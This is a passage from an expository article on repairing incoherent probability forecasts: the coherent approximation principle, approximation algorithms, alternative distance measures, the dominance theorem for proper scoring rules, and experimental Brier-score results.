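A judge who gives probabilities of 0.8 for "warm", 0.7 for "rainy" and 0.4 for "warm and rainy" has not committed the conjunction fallacy. But these answers are still incoherent, because they imply a probability of 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.1 for "warm or rainy", and no probability can exceed 1.

All such shapes are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the shape stays inside it. This is why CAP gives a unique result. If two coherent sets were tied for nearest to a judge's answers, the set halfway between them would also be coherent, by convexity, and it would be nearer still.

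### Panels that contradict themselves or skip questions

For a panel, CAP pools every answer from every judge and looks for one coherent set of probabilities that is as near as possible to all of them. If judge i gives the probability yᵢⱼ to event j, and pⱼ is the panel's repaired probability for that event, CAP minimizes

Σᵢ Σⱼ (pⱼ − yᵢⱼ)²,

where the sum covers only the questions that each judge answered.

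CAP simplifies to averaging the answers to each question and then repairing the averages, with more weight on questions that more judges answered. This works because if k judges answer the same question and their mean is ȳ, their squared distances from p add up to k(p − ȳ)² plus a constant. If all the judges are coherent and answer every question, the averages need no repair, and CAP gives the equal-weight average.

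The table shows the difference for Chris's panel, whose average was incoherent.

| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| q | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| p and q | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The averages break only the rule that "p and q" cannot be more probable than q. CAP moves these two probabilities to their midpoint and does not change the probability of p.

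Averaging can also fail when every judge is coherent. Predd and colleagues describe a second panel, in which each member skips a question.

| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| q | 0.20 | – | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| p and q | – | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Bob thinks "p and q" is fairly likely and did not judge q, while Alice and Chris think q is unlikely. The averages for q and for "p and q" are incoherent because they come from different people. Repairing each judge's probabilities separately would not help, because each judge is already coherent.

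Predd and colleagues point out that experts often have good reasons to skip a question. A market analyst may feel unqualified to forecast technology shares but be willing to say how they move with currency markets. Skipping also lets judges express ignorance without answering 50%. An organizer could prevent contradictions by asking only about logically unrelated events, but would then lose information. For example, a geopolitical expert may have useful information about both an attack on a particular city and an attack on any city.

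### Why exact repair is hard to compute

The direct way to apply CAP is to assign a probability to every combination of outcomes and adjust these probabilities until the answers they imply are as close as possible to the judges' answers. With n yes-or-no events, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Ten events have 1,024 combinations, which standard optimization software can handle, but thirty have more than a billion.

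We can't expect better software to solve the problem in general, because applying CAP is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether all the statements in a list can be true together. No known method solves every case of that problem in a reasonable time. To see the connection, suppose we take a list of logical statements, such as "p or q" and "r or not p", and give each a probability of 1. These probabilities are coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together, and CAP leaves probabilities unchanged exactly when they are coherent. A program that could apply CAP to any set of probabilities could therefore also solve every case of the satisfiability problem.

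Osherson and Vardi therefore settled for an approximation. Their program, SAPA (Simulated Annealing over Probability Arrays), uses a general search method called simulated annealing, which makes small random changes to a candidate solution and keeps the ones that improve it. Early on it also keeps some changes that make the solution worse, so that it doesn't get stuck at the first fairly good solution it finds. SAPA could handle very complex statements and was much better than standard software, but it still took many hours to combine the forecasts of a panel of reasonable size.

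### Repairing small groups of answers in turn

Predd and colleagues found a much faster approximation that relies on people usually judging simple statements. In their data, no question combined more than two basic events, so they could sort the answers into small overlapping groups, such as p, q and "p and q", with at most three answers in each. Their program uses a procedure called alternating projections, which repairs one group at a time without changing the other answers. Repairing one group can make an overlapping group incoherent, so the program cycles through the groups until the numbers settle.

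Suppose Nadia also gives 0.3 to "not Armstrong". There are now two groups. In one, the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin must add up to the probability for "Armstrong or Aldrin". In the other, the probabilities for Armstrong and "not Armstrong" must add up to one.

| After repairing | Armstrong | Aldrin | Armstrong or Aldrin | Not Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
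| Armstrong, Aldrin, either | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| Armstrong, not Armstrong | 0.650 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.350 |
| Armstrong, Aldrin, either | 0.633 | 0.183 | 0.817 | 0.350 |
| Armstrong, not Armstrong | 0.642 | 0.183 | 0.817 | 0.358 |
| Many rounds | 0.640 | 0.180 | 0.820 | 0.360 |

The last row is the exact CAP solution. Armstrong ends at 0.64 instead of 0.60 because Nadia's answer to the extra question has the same effect as a second estimate of 0.7.

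The method has two limitations. The first is that it guarantees only local coherence, meaning that each group is coherent on its own. Suppose a detective gives each of three suspects a 50% chance of having taken part in a burglary, and a 0% chance that any two of them did it together. The answers for the butler, the cook and "both the butler and the cook" are coherent, and so are the answers for the other two pairs. The program would change nothing, even though the three possibilities exclude one another and add up to 150%. Larger groups would catch more of these contradictions but take longer to repair. With only one event in each group, the method just averages the judges' answers, and with every event in a single group, it is the same as full CAP.

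The other limitation is that the result may not be the nearest set of answers, even among those that are locally coherent. Predd and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees the nearest set only if the constraints are affine, meaning equations such as P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Many rules of probability are inequalities. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.3 to "rain", 0.5 to "rain and wind" and 0.9 to "rain and cold". If the program begins with "rain" and "rain and wind", it moves both to 0.4. It then moves "rain" and "rain and cold" to 0.65 and stops, because the answers no longer break any rule. The nearest coherent answers are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The forecaster's 0.5 for "rain and wind" became coherent once "rain" rose to 0.65, but the program had already lowered it to 0.4 and didn't restore it. A variant called Dykstra's algorithm avoids this by undoing a group's earlier correction before repairing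 the group again.

Predd and colleagues tested the method on five sets of forecasts that other researchers had collected. In the largest, 47 business students at Rice University had each judged 34 events about ten stocks, making 1,598 forecasts based on 30 basic events. The program combined these forecasts in about 10 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, whereas SAPA had reportedly taken several hours. In all five sets, the numbers settled within ten rounds. The approximation seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. When they repaired each student's stock forecasts separately, a problem small enough to solve exactly, the average Brier score was 0.273 with their method and 0.272 with exact CAP.

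### Incoherence as measurement error

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, give a statistical reason for minimizing squared changes. They compare the judge to a surveyor whose measurements of a triangle's three angles don't add up to 180 degrees. The surveyor assumes that the true angles do, and corrects the measurements to fit. Similarly, Lindley and colleagues assume that a judge has coherent underlying probabilities and makes random errors in stating them. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, and nothing else is known about the underlying probabilities, then the best estimates of them are the coherent numbers with the smallest total squared distance from the judge's answers. CAP gives the same estimates for a single judge.

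The model also implies that an answer should change more when the judge is less sure of it, because its error is likely to be larger. Lindley and colleagues suggest asking judges for a range around each probability and making each correction proportional to the square of the range's width. If Nadia's range for Aldrin is twice as wide as each of her other two, her answer for Aldrin changes by four sixths of the 0.3 gap and the other two change by one sixth each. Her repaired answers are then 0.65, 0.10 and 0.75.

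Another option is to measure errors in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which stretches the ends of the probability scale. An error of 0.05 matters more when the probability is 0.02 than when it is 0.5, and people tend to be more precise near the ends. Lindley and colleagues asked someone for the probability of dying from each of five kinds of cause, and the answers added up to only 0.83. Least squares on the ordinary scale raises every answer by 0.034. On the log-odds scale, the increases range from 0.01 for the least likely causes to 0.06 for the most likely.

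This approach estimates what the judge really thinks, but a decision-maker may want to know what to believe after hearing the judge. Lindley and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. Suppose a judge gives 0.6 to an event and 0.3 to its denial. Repair changes the event's probability to 0.65. Suppose also that the decision-maker had thought the event as likely as not, and knows that the judge's underlying probabilities are typically around 0.73 for events that happen and 0.27 for events that don't. The judge's answers are then much more typical of events that happen, and in Lindley and colleagues' worked example the decision-maker should give the event a probability of 0.77. This calculation requires knowledge of the judge's accuracy, which is often missing in the cases where people turn to coherence.

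The assumption that errors are random is also questionable. In both the noise model and the Bayesian sampler, judges' answers are biased toward 50%, and least squares removes only part of that bias. Suppose four exclusive cases cover every possibility, with correct probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With d = 0.1, a judge's answers average 0.66, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18, which add up to 1.2. Repair subtracts 0.05 from each, which makes the answers coherent but leaves them too close together. The three unlikely cases move from 0.18 to 0.13, much nearer to the correct value, but the likely one falls from 0.66 to 0.61, further from it.

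Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires someone to describe the judge's errors coherently, and that people who are incoherent about the weather may be incoherent about this too. The details may also be hard to obtain from judges in practice. They accept that it will often be enough to show judges their inconsistencies and ask them to fix them, but think a formal model is still useful because it shows what information a good repair requires.

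### Conditional probabilities

So far, every rule has involved only adding and subtracting probabilities. A conditional probability, such as the probability of B given A, written P(B|A), brings in multiplication:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A).

In an example from Lindley and colleagues, a meteorologist gives a 0.4 chance of rain on the first day, a 0.8 chance of rain on the second day if it rains on the first, and a 0.2 chance of rain on both. To be coherent, the third probability must equal the product of the first two, which is 0.32. Since repair can change all three, this constraint contains a product of two unknowns and is no longer linear.

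When judges also estimate conditional probabilities, the coherent answers no longer form a convex set, so averaging coherent judges can produce an incoherent result. Suppose one judge gives 0.2 to A, 0.8 to B given A and 0.16 to "A and B", and another gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16. Both are coherent, but their averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.16, and coherence would require the last to be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A single nearest set of coherent answers is also no longer guaranteed in general. Taking logarithms would turn the multiplication into addition, but the rules that were linear before would stop being linear.

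One can solve such problems numerically or approximate the solution. For the meteorologist, the nearest coherent answers are about 0.35, 0.78 and 0.27. Lindley and colleagues also offer a shortcut that treats the judge as having answered the same question twice. The meteorologist gave 0.2 for rain on both days directly and 0.32 indirectly. A weighted average of the two, with more weight on the more precise one, also comes to about 0.27.

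Asking for conditional probabilities may be worth this trouble because they provide extra estimates of the same probability. Lindley and colleagues imagine a judge who gives a 0.7 chance to an energy crisis in the next decade. The judge also gives a 0.5 chance to a breakthrough in solar power, and a crisis a 0.5 chance with the breakthrough and 0.8 without it. The last three answers imply a 0.65 chance of a crisis, and reconciling them with the direct answer gives 0.67. If all the errors are independent, the reconciled value is 2.7 times as precise as the direct answer. But someone who overestimates the chance of a crisis will probably do so in every version of the question. In a simpler calculation that treats the chance of the breakthrough as known, correlations of 0.5 between the errors reduce the gain in precision from 200% to 50%, while the reconciled value stays at 0.67.

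### Other ways to measure distance

Several researchers have replaced squared distance with measures based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This quantity from information theory measures how much more surprised a person will be, on average, if they rely on one set of probabilities when another is correct. Hess and Levine apply it to each event separately and count both the surprise if the event happens and the surprise if it doesn't. If q is the judge's probability and p the repaired one, the distance is

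f(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Swapping p and q gives a different number, so there are two versions of this repair. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2018) uses another relative of the KL divergence, which leaves out the surprise when an event doesn't happen. If exactly one of the events must happen, Pettigrew's version multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor so that they add up to one.

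The choice can matter a lot. In an example from Hess and Levine, a judge gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.99 to three events, exactly one of which will happen. The table adds the results for squared distance and Pettigrew's measure.

| Distance | Event given 0.10 | Event given 0.60 | Event given 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(p, q) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| f(q, p) | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Squared distance | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
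| Pettigrew's measure | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

With f(p, q), all three answers move by the same amount in log-odds. An answer of 0.99 is so extreme on that scale that it only drops to 0.89, and most of the change falls on the 0.60. Nearly certain answers therefore stay closer to their original values, and answers of 0 or 1 can't move at all, because moving them would make the distance infinite. Chris gave 0 to q and 0.6 to "p and q". Both become 0 under f(p, q), but 0.3 under f(q, p) or squared distance. If Chris had given 0 to q and 1 to "p and q", f(p, q) could not have produced a repair.

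Hess and Levine recommend f(p, q) for forecasters who want to repair their own answers before they are scored with the logarithmic rule, which penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. They recommend f(q, p) for combining independent sources that have each estimated a probability by counting cases. If each source is weighted in proportion to its number of cases, f(q, p) gives the coherent probabilities that make the reported counts most likely. When several judges answer the same question, f(q, p) gives the ordinary mean of their answers. For answers of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, that is 0.30, while f(p, q) gives 0.27.

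When any of these measures is simply added up over the answers given, the result depends on which opinions the judges happen to state, as the extra question about Armstrong showed. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of clouds has in effect also given a 30% chance of no clouds, so stating the second probability adds no information. Hess and Levine argue that when experts are individually coherent, the combined forecast should not depend on which of these equivalent answers they give. They solve this by working out the other probabilities that each expert's answers imply and including those too, while giving every expert the same total weight.

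Their example has four possible cases. The first expert gives 0.5 to "case 1 or 2" and 0.9 to "case 1, 2 or 3", which implies 0.4 for case 3. The second expert gives 0.3 to "case 1 or 2", 0.2 to "case 2 or 3" and 0.6 to case 4. If the repair uses only the stated answers and f(p, q), it gives "case 2 or 3" a probability of 0.25, even though the first expert's answers imply at least 0.4. It also gives case 2 a probability of 0, although the second expert's answers imply 0.1. Including everything that the answers imply raises "case 2 or 3" to 0.46.

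### Repairing before or after averaging

With a panel of incoherent judges, one can repair each judge's probabilities and then average them, or average first and repair the result. Pettigrew asks when the order matters. In his example, two epidemiologists judge whether the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019. Amira gives 0.5 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no", while Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6. Squared-distance repair adds 0.2 to each of Amira's answers and 0.1 to each of Benito's, so "yes" becomes 0.7 for Amira and 0.3 for Benito. Rescaling, the repair that Pettigrew's KL measure produces, makes these 0.83 and 0.25.

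There are also two ways to average, the ordinary mean and the geometric mean. For two judges, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their probabilities. These geometric means are then rescaled to add up to one. The table shows the final probability of "yes" when both judges have equal weight.

| Repair | Average | Repair first | Average first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 |
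| Squared distance | Geometric | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Rescaling | Ordinary | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Rescaling | Geometric | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The order of repairing and averaging makes no difference when squared distance is used with the ordinary mean, or rescaling with the geometric mean. With squared distance, if a judge's probabilities for m exclusive and exhaustive cases add up to S, the repair adds (1 − S)/m to each of them. The average of these corrections across judges equals the correction to the judges' average probabilities. Pettigrew proves that among the Bregman divergences, a large family of distance measures, only squared distance pairs with the ordinary mean in this way and only his KL measure pairs with the geometric mean.

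Pettigrew thinks this is a reason to use matching methods, since otherwise two equally sensible procedures could lead to different decisions, with no justification for choosing between them. He also gives a reason to prefer squared distance and the ordinary mean. In his example, two more epidemiologists, both coherent, give probabilities for a pandemic in 2019, in 2020, in neither year, and in either year. The ordinary mean gives 0.7 for "2019 or 2020" whether one averages that answer directly or adds the averages for 2019 and 2020. With the KL measure, minimizing the distance over all four answers gives 0.728, but taking geometric means of the separate cases and adding those for 2019 and 2020 gives 0.743.

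The result for squared distance can fail when Pettigrew's formula, which adds the same amount to every answer, produces negative probabilities. Suppose one judge gives 0.90, 0.80 and 0.05 to three exclusive and exhaustive cases. The formula would subtract 0.25 from each, leaving the last at −0.20. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.55, 0.45 and 0. If a second judge gives coherent answers of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, repairing first and then averaging gives 0.375, 0.275 and 0.35, but averaging first and then repairing gives 0.425, 0.325 and 0.25.

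The same thing happens on the panel where all three members answered every question. Repairing Chris's answers alone moves q and "p and q" to 0.3 each, which makes the panel's averages 0.20 for q and 0.17 for "p and q". CAP, which in effect averages first, gives 0.18 for both. Alice gave q a higher probability than "p and q", so averaging first offsets part of Chris's contradiction before the repair. Weighting judges by their incoherence requires repairing each judge separately at least once, because the panel's average doesn't show whose answers were incoherent.

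## Does repairing incoherence make forecasts more accurate?

CAP improved Nadia's Brier score without using the actual outcomes, so we can check how her repaired probabilities would have scored if the outcomes had been different. The table shows the sum of her three squared errors in each possible case.

| First man on the Moon | Original answers (0.7, 0.3, 0.7) | Repaired answers (0.6, 0.2, 0.8) | Change |
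|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | 0.27 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| Aldrin | 1.07 | 1.04 | −0.03 |
| Someone else | 1.07 | 1.04 | −0.03 |

The total falls by 0.03 in every case, so Nadia could have known before the landing that the repaired answers would score better than her own.

### The dominance theorem

One set of probabilities dominates another if it gets a better total score however the events turn out. De Finetti first linked dominance to coherence, using squared error as the score. Lindley extended the result to many other scoring rules in 1982, but his version required a mathematical transformation of the judge's numbers to be coherent, rather than the numbers themselves, which made the result hard to interpret. In their paper on scoring rules, Predd and colleagues removed this complication. They proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that dominates it,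 and that no other set scores at least as well as a coherent set in every case. The theorem covers any finite list of events and any proper scoring rule that is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a probability never makes the score jump.

In their example, a judge gives a probability of 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a second event that must happen whenever the first does. They compare these answers with a coherent pair, 0.60 and 0.90. The table adds the pair that CAP would choose.

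| What happens | Incoherent (0.95, 0.55) | Coherent (0.60, 0.90) | Nearest coherent (0.75, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Only the second | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent pairs dominate the incoherent one, but neither dominates the other. The nearest pair has the larger guaranteed gain, improving the total by at least 0.08, whereas the other pair might improve it by only 0.035.

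### Why the theorem is true

For squared error, the proof is geometric. Let f be the point that represents the judge's answers, v the corner that represents the truth, and g the coherent point nearest to f. The total squared error is the squared distance from f to v.

Nadia's coherent answers form a flat triangle, and the shortest line from her point to the triangle meets it at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem,

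|f − v|² = |f − g|² + |g − v|².

The left side is the error of her original answers, and the last term is the error of the repaired ones. They differ by |f − g|², the square of her incoherence score (ι² = 0.03).

When g lies on an edge of the coherent set, the angle at g between f and v can be more than 90 degrees. It can't be less, because a small step from g toward v would then bring us closer to f. That step would end at another coherent point, since the coherent set is convex, so g could not have been the nearest coherent point to f. The equals sign above therefore becomes "greater than or equal to", and repair lowers the total squared error by at least ι². In the example with two events, ι² is 0.08, and repair lowers the error by exactly 0.08 in two of the cases and by 0.48 in the third.

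The other half of the theorem holds because a coherent f is a weighted average of the corners. If we use those weights as probabilities, the expected error of any rival set h exceeds that of f by |f − h|², so h must do worse in at least one case. A similar calculation shows that ι², the square of the incoherence score, is the largest gain in accuracy that replacing an incoherent f can guarantee. If we weight the cases by the probabilities that g implies, the average gain from replacing f with h is |f − g|² − |h − g|², which cannot exceed ι².

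The proof works for any v in the coherent set, including the points between the corners. Repair therefore also brings a judge's answers closer to the true chances of the events, which are also coherent. The proof also works for one rule at a time, because the truth satisfies every rule. Predd and colleagues use this to show that each step of their fast method improves the total Brier score or leaves it unchanged.

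### Other scoring rules

Predd and colleagues extend the proof to other proper scoring rules by replacing squared distance with a Bregman divergence that matches the rule. If a judge believes p and announces x, the divergence is the extra penalty the judge should expect for not announcing p. This penalty is (x − p)² for the Brier score and f(p, q) for the logarithmic rule, which explains why Hess and Levine recommend f for the logarithmic rule.

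The guarantee can fail if the repair uses the wrong measure. Hess and Levine's judge gave probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.99 to three events, exactly one of which will happen. If the first event happens, the logarithmic penalties for the three answers add up to 7.82. Repair with f(p, q) lowers this total to 7.03, and the reduction is 0.79 whichever event happens. Repair by squared distance gives the first event a probability of zero, so the penalty is infinite if that event happens.

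Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for discontinuous scores. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) answers this question when the number of possible cases is finite. Pettigrew had already announced a version for continuous scores that are not sums of separate scores for each question. His proof had flaws, but Nielsen and Pruss each found a correct one. Pruss then identified the weakest condition that can replace continuity, and described a proper scoring rule that does not meet it.

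In Pruss's example there are two possible cases, and higher scores are better. The score jumps as the forecast passes 50%, so every coherent forecast scores at most about 0.71 in at least one case. The scoring rule could give some incoherent forecast 1.2 in both cases and still be proper, and no coherent forecast would dominate it. This exception matters little in practice, because the Brier and logarithmic scores have no such jumps.

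### Single questions and absolute error

The guarantee applies to a judge's total error across the whole set of answers, so repair can make a single answer worse. If Aldrin had been the first man on the Moon, repair would have lowered Nadia's probability for the right answer from 0.3 to 0.2 and raised its squared error from 0.49 to 0.64. Her total squared error would still have fallen, because the errors on her other two answers would have dropped by a combined 0.18.

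Someone who cares about only one of the questions therefore has no guarantee that the repair will make that answer more accurate, and no other method could provide one. A single probability is always coherent on its own, so by the second half of the theorem no other number can be more accurate both if the event happens and if it doesn't. The theorem allows some questions to have more weight, which *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) defends on the grounds that some things are more important to know than others. But giving a question more weight only makes the repair change its answer less. If Aldrin has ten times the weight of each of the other questions, Nadia's 0.3 falls only to about 0.286, which is still less accurate than 0.3 if it was Aldrin.

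The guarantee also doesn't extend to absolute error, which is not a proper score. Suppose a judge gives each horse in a three-horse race a 0.2 chance of winning. The answers add up to only 0.6, so repair raises each to one third. Whichever horse wins, the total squared error falls from 0.72 to 0.67, but the total absolute error rises from 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.20 to 1.33. Giving every horse a zero chance would result in an even lower total absolute error of 1.00.

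Had the judge's answers added up to more than one, repair would have lowered the absolute error. If n exclusive cases cover every possibility and the judge's probabilities for them add up to S, repair lowers the total absolute error by

(n − 2)(S − 1) / n,

as long as it doesn't push any answer to zero. The result is negative for the horse race, where S is 0.6, and zero for a statement and its denial. For three or more cases, people's probabilities usually add up to more than one, so repair will usually improve their MAE too. But this depends on the direction in which people tend to err, so a judge whose answers add up to too little can expect the opposite.

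### Conditional probabilities

To score a conditional probability, we have to decide what to do when the condition isn't met. *Quasi Conjunction, Quasi Disjunction, T-norms and T-conorms* (2013) describes an extension of de Finetti's approach that counts the squared error only if the condition holds. A forecast for "rain tomorrow if it rains today" gets no penalty if today is dry. Under this rule, a set of forecasts is still coherent exactly when no other set dominates it, meaning that no other set never scores worse and sometimes scores better. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) cites a theorem that extends this result to every bounded, continuous and strictly proper score.

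However, the nearest coherent set may no longer dominate the original answers. Lindley and colleagues describe a meteorologist who judged the chances of rain on the first day, rain on the second day if it rains on the first, and rain on both days. The table compares the meteorologist's original answers with the nearest coherent set and with another coherent set.

| Weather | Original (0.4, 0.8, 0.2) | Nearest coherent (0.347, 0.776, 0.269) | Another coherent set (0.352, 0.740, 0.260) |
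|---|---|---|---|
| Dry on the first day | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Rain on both days | 1.040 | 1.011 | 1.035 |
| Rain on the first day only | 1.040 | 1.101 | 1.035 |

If it rains on the first day only, the nearest coherent answers do worse than the meteorologist's own. The geometric proof fails here because the set of coherent answers is not convex, so a small step from the nearest point toward the truth can lead outside it. The answers in the last column dominate the meteorologist's, although they are slightly further away.

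Researchers have developed methods specifically for repairing conditional probabilities. *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments* (Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari, 2009) proposes a new distance measure for judges who give ranges instead of single numbers. *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic data sets* (Baioletti and Capotorti, 2023) uses mixed integer programming, a kind of optimization in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. This avoids the exponential growth in memory use of some earlier methods.

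### Going only part of the way

Full coherence across many questions takes more calculation than a person can manage, so philosophers have asked whether it helps to get closer. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, showed that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. One is to move every answer the same fraction of the way toward its repaired value. With squared error, moving by a fraction λ lowers the total by at least

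λ(2 − λ)ι².

Moving halfway to the repaired answers therefore gives three quarters of the guaranteed gain. Nadia's answers would become 0.65, 0.25 and 0.75. If it was Armstrong, their total squared error would be 0.2475, compared with 0.27 originally and 0.24 after full repair.

Other ways of reducing incoherence can make a forecast much less accurate. Nadia would be perfectly coherent if she said she was certain that it was Aldrin, but her total squared error would rise from 0.27 to 2.

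In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic objects to the stronger idea that the less incoherent of two people is to that extent more rational. In Babic's example, A and B have opinions about the unknown chance θ that a coin lands tails. Each spreads belief over the possible values of θ along a curve, and coherence requires the area under the curve to be one. A's curve, 1/(1 − θ), has an infinite area, while B's, 1/√[θ(1 − θ)], has an area of π, so B is closer to coherence.

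They toss the coin once and update by multiplying their curves by the chance of the result, which is θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads. After tails, A's area is still infinite and B's is π/2, so B is still closer to coherence. After heads, A's curve is flat with an area of exactly one, which makes A perfectly coherent, while B's area is again π/2. Babic argues that who is more rational should not depend on the toss of a coin.

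The example relies on A and B not rescaling their curves to an area of one after the toss. Babic deliberately leaves this step out because it would remove the incoherence that the comparison is about. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, instead ask which plans for learning from evidence would add to the incoherence a person already has. Their characters Jane and Clara both give 0.4 to "A and B", 0.4 to "B without A", 0.9 to B and 0.1 to "not B" (A and B are now propositions). A bettor who stakes at most $1 on each bet can already guarantee a profit of $0.10 from either of them. If B turns out to be true, Jane plans to give A a probability of 0.5, which adds nothing to the guaranteed profit, as would any value between 4/9 and 5/9. Clara plans to give A only 0.3, which adds about $0.13.

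Babic's objection concerns comparisons between people, so it doesn't affect the guarantee that one person's answers improve as they move toward their own repaired values. But that guarantee doesn't mean that a more coherent way of thinking is more accurate. *Accuracy and Coherence*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that, beyond a certain point, changes in reasoning that make judgments more accurate often also make them less coherent. The Bayesian sampler's correction for small samples is an example. Repairing the answers afterward avoids this trade-off, because a judge can make the correction first and someone else can then repair the resulting answers.

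### The bias that remains

In the noise model, least-squares repair removes only part of the bias. In the earlier example of four exclusive cases with correct probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, repair reduces the sum of squared distances from those probabilities by about half, from 0.0208 to 0.0108.

We can see why by applying the repair to the formula for the mean estimate. With n exclusive cases that cover every possibility, the repaired estimate averages

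(1 − 2d)P(A) + 2d/n,

provided that no answer reaches zero. Before repair the answers lie too close to 50%, and afterward they lie too close to 1/n, an equal share for each case.

If the noise model were exactly right, one could also remove the rest of the bias. The answers add up to 1 + (n − 2)d on average, so a total of 1.2 for four cases implies that d is 0.1. The likely case's repaired answer averages 0.61. Subtracting 2d/n from it and dividing by 1 − 2d gives (0.61 − 0.05)/0.8 = 0.7, the correct probability. In practice, random variation in one judge's answers would make this estimate of d unreliable, and an excess due to unpacking would distort it. The method also can't estimate d from yes-or-no questions, because the two answers add up to 1 on average whatever the value of d.

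### What experiments found

The theorem already shows that exact repair improves the Brier score, so experiments are mainly useful for measuring the size of the gain and testing other measures of accuracy. In *Probability bootstrapping*, Osherson, Shafir and colleagues (1997) fitted coherent probabilities to people's incoherent judgments in two domains. In both, the fitted probabilities were closer than the original judgments to how often the events actually occurred. Frequencies counted from a single set of records are coherent, so the theorem would guarantee this result for an exact least-squares repair if closeness were also measured by squared distance.

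In the 2001 study that proposed finding the nearest coherent distribution, Osherson and colleagues asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and compound weather events. No student's estimates were coherent. The repaired probabilities were close to the original estimates and reliably more accurate, as measured by squared error.

Predd and colleagues give more detailed results from the five panels on which they tested their fast repair method. Besides the business students who forecast stocks, the panels included students forecasting economic indicators, basketball fans forecasting two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners judging local house prices and pollution. Each person judged 10 basic events and 24 compound ones, such as "p and q" or "p or not q". The table shows the average Brier score per answer. In the last two columns, the panel's probabilities replace each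 judge's own on the questions that judge answered.

| Panel | Judges | Original answers | Each judge repaired | Plain average | Pooled and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, game 1 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, game 2 | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
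| Houses and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each judge separately lowered the Brier score by between 9% and 19%. Mandel and colleagues later reported a 61% reduction in error among intelligence analysts on a different kind of task. Averaging alone did better than repair alone on every panel except the stock forecasters. Doing both did best on all five panels, lowering the score relative to the plain average by 14% for stocks and by 3% to 7% for the others. The stock panel probably gained most because its questions drew on 30 basic events instead of 10, so fewer students would have answered the same compound question. That leaves fewer answers to average, but repair can also combine answers to different questions that share an event.

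The theorem guarantees that pooling and repairing will beat both the original answers and the plain average. Predd and colleagues suggest that it also predicts the gain over repairing each judge separately, but it doesn't guarantee that gain. In the earlier example, one judge gave 0.90, 0.80 and 0.05 to three exclusive cases, and a coherent colleague gave 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70. If the third case happens, their combined squared error is about 1.65 after separate repair and 1.70 after pooling and repair. Pooling's consistent advantage over separate repair in the five panels is therefore an empirical finding.

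The original answers about stocks and houses had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 that a judge gets by always answering 50%. If the basic events were independent and each as likely as not, a judge who knew nothing else about them could improve on 0.25 by giving 50% to each basic event, 25% to each "and" question and 75% to each "or" question. The expected score would be about 0.206. The real events may not fit these assumptions, but the comparison suggests that some of the gain from repair comes from giving "and" questions lower probabilities than "or" questions, which someone who knew nothing about stocks or basketball could also do.

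Predd and colleagues also measured accuracy by slope, which is the average probability that judges gave to events that happened minus the average they gave to events that didn't. A higher slope is better, but the theorem doesn't cover slope. For the judge who gave 0.90, 0.80 and 0.05, repair produces 0.55, 0.45 and 0. If the first case happens, the total squared error improves from 0.65 to 0.41, but the slope worsens from 0.475 to 0.325.

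| Panel | Original answers | Each judge repaired | Pooled and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.114 |
| Economic indicators | 0.153 | 0.172 | 0.153 |
| Basketball, game 1 | 0.140 | 0.186 | 0.173 |
| Basketball, game 2 | 0.141 | 0.169 | 0.150 |
| Houses and pollution | 0.129 | 0.210 | 0.202 |

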